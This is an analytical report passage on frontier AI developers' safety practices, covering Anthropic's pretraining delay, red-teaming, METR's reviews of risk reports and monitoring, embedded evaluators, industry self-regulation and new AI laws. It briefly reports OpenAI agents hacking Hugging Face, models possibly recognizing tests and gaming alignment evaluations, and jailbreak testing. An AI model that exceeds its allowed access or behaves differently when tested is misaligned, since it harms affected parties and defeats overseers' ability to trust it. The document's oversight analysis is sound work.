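Anthropic still announced a delay nine months after it dropped the general promise. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.) According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei said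 no incident had prompted the decision.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

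The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it while AI took over more of the research. The group projects that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland still wants a far longer slowdown because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares it to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour near a cliff in thick fog.

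Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Releasing a model six weeks late may lose Anthropic a lot of business but delay the world's access to the dangerous capability by only a few days. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but it does little to show that one company's delay protects anyone else for long.

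Anthropic's six-week delay also doesn't fit the theory of paper adoption, which predicts promises without action. In its February 2026 review of its old policy, Anthropic credited the policy with better safeguards but mentioned no pause in training. The delay came later, when the promise was weaker. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and describes the delay and Anthropic's other steps as a demonstration of its belief in the laws he proposes. Since a demonstration is meant to be seen, Anthropic may have acted partly to gain respect, but it still delayed for six weeks.

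The delay is less convincing as evidence of a lasting practice, because it was voluntary and Anthropic could choose differently next time. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published the standard that its security and alignment must meet, and then waited beyond January because they did not meet it.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Security theater means precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to the way companies and governments talk about red-teaming. The paper compares six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveys the research on the subject.

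A study of red-teaming found little agreement on what it is for or what should follow from it. Some exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Testers with limited time and a vague goal sometimes repeated the easiest attack and left harder ones untried. Organizers published examples of the harmful behavior in only half of the six cases the study examined, though one released all 38,961 of its attacks. Several paid experts but did not disclose the cost.

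Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they say that presenting it as an answer to every worry about a model's safety "verges on security theater". Their six cases date from 2023 or earlier and came from public reports, so the study can't show how often companies ignored what their testers found.

A company can refute the charge that its testing exists only on paper, at least for a particular release, by showing that a test changed that release. Feffer and colleagues propose questions that red-teamers should answer, such as how much risk is acceptable, who has to fix the problems and how anyone will know whether the fix worked. Good answers, together with a record of the original plan, would be strong evidence of such a change.

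| Evidence | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A release plan written before the test | The developer would have made the same change anyway |
| A pass mark written before the test | The developer chose a standard that the model had already met |
| A dated finding, followed by a delay or new safeguard | The change had some other cause |
| A second test after the repair | The repair was only for show |
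| An outsider who has seen all of these records | The developer left out the inconvenient parts |

Meta's release of Muse Spark offers some evidence that safety practices can change what a developer does, because a threshold Meta had already set led it to add protections. But Meta itself judged that those protections were good enough. Red-teaming also led OpenAI to add stricter filters to DALL-E, which was a real change, though a fairly easy one. Neither case looks like a practice kept only for show. There is much less public evidence that red-teaming has made a developer cancel a release or postpone one for months.

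A long run of releases with no visible changes after testing would be suspicious, even if each one had an innocent explanation. Suppose honest testing has a 20% chance of forcing a visible change each time. The chance that ten releases in a row go ahead unchanged is then 0.8^10, or about 11%. The 20% is a guess, and a developer that repairs its models early in training would have fewer visible changes. But the calculation shows why outsiders should look at a developer's whole record rather than its latest model.

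Developers can also set red-teaming goals that barely address releases. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. To its credit, Anthropic had published the goal and the comparison in advance. However, Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, and a better way to find flaws protects people only if the company acts on them.

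### How well does a leading adopter carry out its own practice?

The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's review of one of the risk reports that Anthropic's framework now requires every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One claim is that the models probably can't do much harm without being noticed. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

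METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

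These are serious criticisms of the company with the highest safety grade. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, that protection will shrink as they become more capable, and Anthropic's tests may not give much warning.

The review is still evidence against the view that Anthropic adopted the practice only on paper. Meyer and Rowan expect an organization that does so to avoid close inspection, but Anthropic gave a critic its private report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and didn't alter the conclusions. The shortcomings seem to come more from attempting something that nobody yet knows how to do well, as the capacity explanation predicts. But the state of the science doesn't explain all of them, since a company as rich as Anthropic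 could probably monitor its own models more closely now.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, because they did it before Anthropic agreed to give evaluators access similar to its own staff's. The review also came too late to change the release of the models it covered, which Anthropic was already using or selling. It could have influenced the training delay that Amodei announced six weeks later, but he didn't give it as a reason.

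METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. The review again agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, and adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research only a week before July 15. Under the new version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress at about its usual pace, which Anthropic reasoned might happen.

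That definition is defensible, but it lets Anthropic decide when its own strictest promises take effect. A model counts as "highly capable" under the policy only when Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic admits that this threshold is hard to define, and METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have passed it. Until Anthropic reaches that conclusion, neither of the clauses that would require it to delay can apply to a model it already has, and outside review of a heavily redacted risk report is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

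## Can leading developers and industry bodies pass practices on?

Leading developers already pass on their methods. A newcomer can copy published tests, download free software to run them, hire people who have done the work elsewhere and invite the same outside evaluators. Making another company act on a bad result is much harder. The American nuclear industry came closest, with help from insurers and a regulator that could shut plants down. The American chemical industry tried it without penalties, and its members' pollution fell no faster than other companies'.

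### How know-how moves between developers

Published methods reach the most people, because anyone can read how OpenAI recruits red-teamers or how Anthropic ran its trials with biologists. But people don't always follow a written method when a deadline is close. Anthropic's staff surely knew the elicitation techniques that they left out of some 2024 evaluations, but they lacked a routine that made someone check, and a paper can't supply one.

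Software can pass on a practice more directly than a paper because developers can run it. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for evaluating models. The user chooses a set of tasks, how the model attempts them (for example, with several tries or access to a web browser) and how to score the answers. The same test works on almost any model, and a companion collection offers many ready-made tests. This can save a small developer months of engineering. METR, which had built its own system, switched to Inspect.

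Developers who use Inspect still have to judge whether a score of 43% is dangerous, and whether better prompting would have produced 60%. Evaluators also keep some of the most sensitive questions private, because publishing them could help people build weapons and would let developers train models on the answers. Z.ai published its CyberGym score without judging the risk, as one would expect if evaluation software spreads faster than the ability to interpret its results.

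People take that judgment with them when they change jobs. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work. California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Departing evaluators have to leave documents behind, but they still remember which tests gave misleading results and how long a trial really takes.

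*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) used patents to follow semiconductor engineers who moved between companies. The new employer learned more from them when they worked outside its core technology and when it was less committed to its existing ways of working. This is mildly encouraging for spreading safety practices through hiring, since they are outside the core business of most developers. But new employees don't bring the authority they had in their old jobs, which was also a problem for Indonesia's American-trained officers.

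Outside evaluators work with several developers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments. After five such assessments, an evaluator should know which kinds of monitoring tend to fail and what companies usually forget to hand over.

METR can pass on only part of what it learns from developers. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR can therefore advise a developer to check for a common mistake but can't describe how a competitor fixed it. Without these rules, developers would probably not give METR access.

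The Frontier Model Forum is meant to let developers share information with each other that they would not share with everyone. It holds workshops and publishes technical reports on evaluations and risk thresholds. It also helped set up a fund for safety research that started with more than $10 million. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so each member has a selfish reason to want this information.

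There is no public record of how often members use the agreement or of a shared warning delaying a release. The Forum also doesn't publish inspections or grades of its members.

Some of the know-how that other developers would need doesn't exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. A developer that copied everything the leaders do would be as uncertain about this risk as they are.

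### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

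Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with simulated misuse, including requests related to biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70%, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

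The exercise was useful partly because it checked the evaluations as well as the models. A team that only evaluates its own models can unknowingly design an evaluation around their habits, and testing another company's model may expose the mistake. OpenAI found, for instance, that its automated grader had misjudged some of the jailbreak answers. Each company could also see which dangers the other thought worth measuring.

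The exercise was still modest. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Both companies were among the most active adopters, and slower adopters could learn only from what the two published. Each company also chose what to publish about a direct competitor. It might go easy on the competitor in the hope of the same treatment, or look hard for flaws that would make its own products seem safer.

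Commercial rivalry threatened the arrangement that same summer. On August 1, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, so the arrangement continued at Anthropic's discretion.

### How embedded assessors spread

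An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months and sees material that ordinary testers don't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main argument for the practice, citing OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to Apollo, tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

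The practice went from a plan to a promise at two rival companies in less than a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | METR plans regular risk assessments with AI companies |
| February–March 2026 | METR tries this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| September 12 | Amodei promises evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises "employee-like" access too |
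| September 18 | More than 100 researchers and others publish minimum conditions for such work |
| September 29 | Six companies sign an accord at the White House that calls for outside auditors |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that six METR staff have started |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |

The two companies' terms differ considerably. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, published its conditions in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

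| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

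METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. Under OpenAI's plan, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behavior in one large training run. A second assessment will then cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

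NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI's program falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

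The rule about internal-only models may be the most important restriction on Transluce. Embedding is supposed to reveal what happens before a release, but under this rule the public won't hear about some of it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will get the full report. Transluce will also publish a list of the access requests OpenAI turned down. Outsiders can learn something from such a list, and most earlier arrangements didn't provide one.

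Anthropic has not fully kept its own promise either. Amodei said in September that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). By October the terms allowed some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic then redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

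### Imitation, pressure or parallel planning?

The evaluators had clearly been planning this for a long time. METR announced periodic assessments with AI companies in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), ten months before either chief executive made a promise. In the pilot exercise that followed, all four companies let METR work with their most capable internal models. Apollo had also spent a couple of months preparing to embed staff. This preparation explains how Anthropic could start within about a month of its promise, but not why two chief executives made the same promise on the same Saturday.

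Both companies were under pressure that week. Nolan describes the Hugging Face break-in, a second incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about, and talk of urgent regulation in Washington. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

The White House accord then added a more formal kind of pressure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that an independent outsider should check whether their safety controls work. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. OpenAI presents its program as a way of keeping that commitment, but Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

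Altman's promise looks like imitation, since it followed Amodei's within hours and offered the same kind of access. Leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also publicly supported embedding by the time the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) came out six days later. But OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise more closely than its practice. On September 22 it said that outsiders could assess models during training, and Constantin noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that the company had named no partner or terms. The terms it published in November were much weaker than Anthropic's.

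Most likely, pressure made both companies want outside assessors, Anthropic's announcement determined the timing and wording of OpenAI's promise, and the evaluators' earlier work made a quick start possible. Microsoft's chief executive supported embedding evaluators, but the company hasn't signed the accord. If Microsoft embeds them anyway, that will be better evidence of imitation than anything OpenAI has done.

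### What happened in other industries

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most hopeful precedent. American electricity companies set it up in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

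INPO sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other plants, who take home what they have seen, so inspections also pass on tacit knowledge. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5 and tells the industry's chief executives the results at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's insurer requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

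The plants' safety record improved greatly. Emergency automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group for separating the two effects.

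Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows that embarrassment is not always enough to change a company's behavior. INPO criticized the plant for years, but the owners did little. In 1987 the regulator closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the company's top management to its directors, and the two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's pressure depended on having the regulator behind it.

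The chemical industry's Responsible Care program began in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to sign up to codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. In its first decade the program had no outside inspections, and the association didn't expel any member for ignoring the codes.

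King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They followed roughly 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the government's register of toxic releases, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared that with its actual emissions. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Simply comparing members with non-members would not have separated the effect of membership from differences in which companies joined. Forum members' high scores in the White House study present the same difficulty.

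A later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that taking part in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. A companion study by the same two economists estimated that it cut industrial accidents by about 69%. Both figures depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined, so neither is exact. But the difference makes sense, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbors breathe most of the pollution. Without penalties, the program seems to have spread the practices that members had their own reasons to want.

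Members also benefited from the program's name. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company had lowered other companies' share prices, and that this happened less after the program began. A member could get this protection without doing any of the work the program called for. The association introduced mandatory outside certification in the 2000s, long after the period King and Lenox studied.

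ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, falls between these two cases. To be certified, a factory has to set its own environmental goals, assign people to them and let an outside auditor check the system, but the standard doesn't limit pollution. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with the Clean Air Act. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more, in a sample of over 3,000.

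Cleaner factories may simply be more willing to get certified. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this by modeling which facilities would join and accounting for earlier emissions and violations, though no such correction is complete. They call the standard's enforcement a "weak sword" because it includes outside audits but no public disclosure of the results and no penalties of its own. Even so, the standard seems to have done more to reduce pollution than Responsible Care's early honor system.

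### What makes peer pressure work

| Program | Who checks | What a careless member loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Peers and INPO staff | Standing among chief executives, cheaper insurance, perhaps the regulator's patience | Large improvement, though INPO was not the only cause |
| Responsible Care, first decade | The company itself | Very little | No improvement in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
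| ISO 14001 | A paid outside auditor | The certificate | Modest improvement |

A small calculation shows why penalties matter. Suppose membership of a club is worth M to a developer, and following the club's rules costs it C after counting any benefit to itself. If the club has a probability q of catching and expelling a member that ignores the rules, a purely self-interested member will follow them only if

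q × M ≥ C

With M = 10 and C = 4, the club has to expel at least 40% of cheats to deter cheating. If it never expels anyone, q is zero and members always gain by cheating. If membership is worth only 3, even certain expulsion wouldn't deter cheating. In the adoption rule used earlier, q × M is one source of the penalty P.

The Frontier Model Forum has no published record of catching or expelling a careless member, and a developer that left would lose only some useful warnings and a little prestige. Members will therefore probably share information about jailbreaks and security threats, which helps each of them, but membership will probably give them little extra reason to postpone a profitable release. This prediction is an inference from the chemical industry, and one documented case of the Forum persuading a member to delay a release would count against it.

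AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's accident will hurt them all. The Hugging Face break-in led to pressure on Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But American nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a plant manager could teach a neighboring company how to run its reactor without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell nearly the same product to the same people.

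### Trade secrets, competition law and developers outside the club

Details that would help another developer copy a safety practice can also help it build a stronger model. Two days before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how much of the redacted evidence was dangerous to reveal.

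Competition law is a smaller obstacle to most practices than developers sometimes imply. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test of whether a model has dangerous biology knowledge is unlikely to break this law. An agreement to delay releases is far riskier because it would keep products off the market. A rule that shuts a competitor out of something it needs is also far riskier. The law is therefore the biggest obstacle to the practices that cost developers most. In December 2024, the American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies less sure what they could do.

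A 2015 American cybersecurity law protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats under certain conditions. A similar exemption for AI safety could cover test results, incidents and perhaps temporary delays, with a government observer present to make sure nobody used it to fix prices.

The hardest problem is that most of the developers with the weakest safety practices don't belong to the industry bodies. None of the five lowest-ranked developers in the 2026 AI Safety Index was in the Forum at the end of 2024. The Forum requires a strong commitment to safety, which keeps out the companies with the most to learn. If it dropped that requirement, it might, like Responsible Care, attract members that only wanted a better reputation. INPO avoided this problem because every American nuclear operator joined and the insurer gave them a reason to stay.

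Any developer can use openly published tools and advice. DeepSeek, for example, can download Inspect and read METR's advice as easily as Anthropic can. Hands-on help is harder to arrange between American and Chinese companies because their governments treat AI as a matter of national security. More help would probably change little at Mistral, since it has ignored the help already on offer.

The White House accord may do more than the Forum to spread safety practices, because xAI signed it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so xAI, which has lagged behind, would be working on them with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six signatories are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.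 If xAI picks an auditor that can publish its findings, its competitors will have helped it adopt better practices. An auditor that reports only to xAI's board could still do some good, but outsiders would be unable to tell.

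## Can laws, customers and investors make laggards adopt?

Legal deadlines can help show whether a developer is unable or unwilling to adopt a safety practice. If a company publishes a framework within weeks of a law requiring one, it could almost certainly have published it earlier. A missed deadline is less informative, because the company may lack the staff or prefer to risk the fine.

So far, the deadlines have changed what existing adopters publish more than they have brought in new adopters. Five of the nine developers in the 2026 AI Safety Index had a safety framework before California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and all five published a new or revised one in the following six months. The other four still had none in June.

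### What the laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) have almost the same definitions and duties. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still obey the Act.

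| Law | Covers | Status on December 5, 2026 | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, publish risk assessments with new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
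| New York RAISE Act | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Registration starts January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit rules a year later | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with the strictest duties from 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2, 2025, and fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

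All three state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). One of Anthropic's two frameworks uses the same thresholds because Anthropic wrote it to comply with California's law.

The state laws let each developer choose its own thresholds, and none sets a test result that must stop a release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said SB 53 basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Still, a company that breaks its own rules now risks a fine as well as bad publicity. The European code goes a little further because signatories agree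 to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they also write the criteria.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how legislators dropped most of the stricter proposals. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes that rule. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but under the final versions of both, developers only have to disclose whether they use it. The leading developers had already adopted most of the measures that became law.

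Illinois is the exception because it kept the outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power, which outsiders have found hard to establish at several companies. But the auditor checks whether the developer obeys the law and its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

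It is unclear how many companies the state laws cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but says that no existing model reaches the computing threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that three models exceed it: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Developers rarely publish computing figures for their models. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai probably fall outside the main rules, and Alibaba easily meets the revenue threshold but may not meet the computing one. The state laws therefore apply mainly to companies that already had frameworks.

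The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 53 minutes. The European maximum, 3% of yearly revenue, is about 11 days' worth. Fines can add up over several violations, and a public case would also harm a company's reputation. But if a developer expected to lose $100 million in sales from a six-week delay, a $1 million fine would not change its decision.

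### Who acted before the deadlines?

The table shows when each developer published or revised a framework. Most of the dates before 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), and many of the later ones come from its 2026 index, for which the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

| Developer | EU code | Before EU duties began (August 2, 2025) | Before SB 53 took effect (January 1, 2026) | Before EU fines became possible (August 2, 2026) |
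|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Version 2.2, May 14 | Separate compliance framework, December 19 | Version 3.0, February 24, then several revisions |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Preparedness Framework 2, April 15 | No new version | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full | Version 2.0, February | Version 3.0, September 22 | Version 3.1, April 17 |
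| Meta | Declined | Version 1.1, July 14 | No new version | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 7 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Draft, February | August 20 and December 30 | June 30 |
| Mistral | Signed in full | None | None | None by June 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No public position | None | None | None by June 3 |

Developers paid attention to legal deadlines. xAI finished its framework two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic published its framework less than two weeks before. OpenAI's document came five months after California's deadline, but about ten weeks before European regulators could impose fines. The company already had a framework it could point to in the meantime.

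The laws don't explain why these companies first adopted frameworks. All twelve published policies that METR compared existed before SB 53 took effect. Most of their developers had signed the Seoul pledge, which set a February 2025 deadline, though some may also have expected regulation.

Whether a company signed the European code is a poor guide to what it does. Meta refused to sign and then published a fuller framework, while Mistral signed the whole code and published no framework. Under the code, however, developers give regulators their full framework and publish only a summary where one is needed. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as such a summary. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework that outsiders can't see. The Institute also finished collecting its evidence two months before regulators could fine anyone, so its evidence can't show how Mistral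 responds to the threat of a fine.

### New practice or new paperwork?

OpenAI responded to the laws mostly with new paperwork. OpenAI (2026) said the new document explains how its existing practices fit the laws, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing severe risks. That framework also includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

Having two documents may make OpenAI's stricter promises harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the company's "high" risk level for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level, and the group said OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. It believed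 this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive test of that ability. Nolan reports that California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

Three months later, OpenAI named the new document as its framework under California law. There is no evidence that the accusation caused this, but a company that keeps its most specific promises separate from its legal commitments is less vulnerable to such complaints. Anthropic also keeps its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies must still avoid misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so their other promises retain some legal force.

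Meta offers better evidence of new practice. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous way for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta told the Future of Life Institute, in almost the same words, that it was developing a procedure for reporting such dangers. It also promised to assess the risks of using its models internally and to send summaries to the authorities as appropriate, which the law also requires. Both steps take staff time, but Meta had plenty of money and could have taken them voluntarily years earlier.

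xAI's record is mixed. In December 2025, xAI described its security as good enough to stop a motivated attacker who isn't backed by a state. Its June 2026 framework also names insiders and state-sponsored attackers as people its security should be designed to stop. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, as the European code does. Its April 2026 safety report already covered manipulation, so at least one of these changes reached its testing. But writing down a security goal is much easier than stopping foreign spies, and the company removed its numerical release limits in the same revision.

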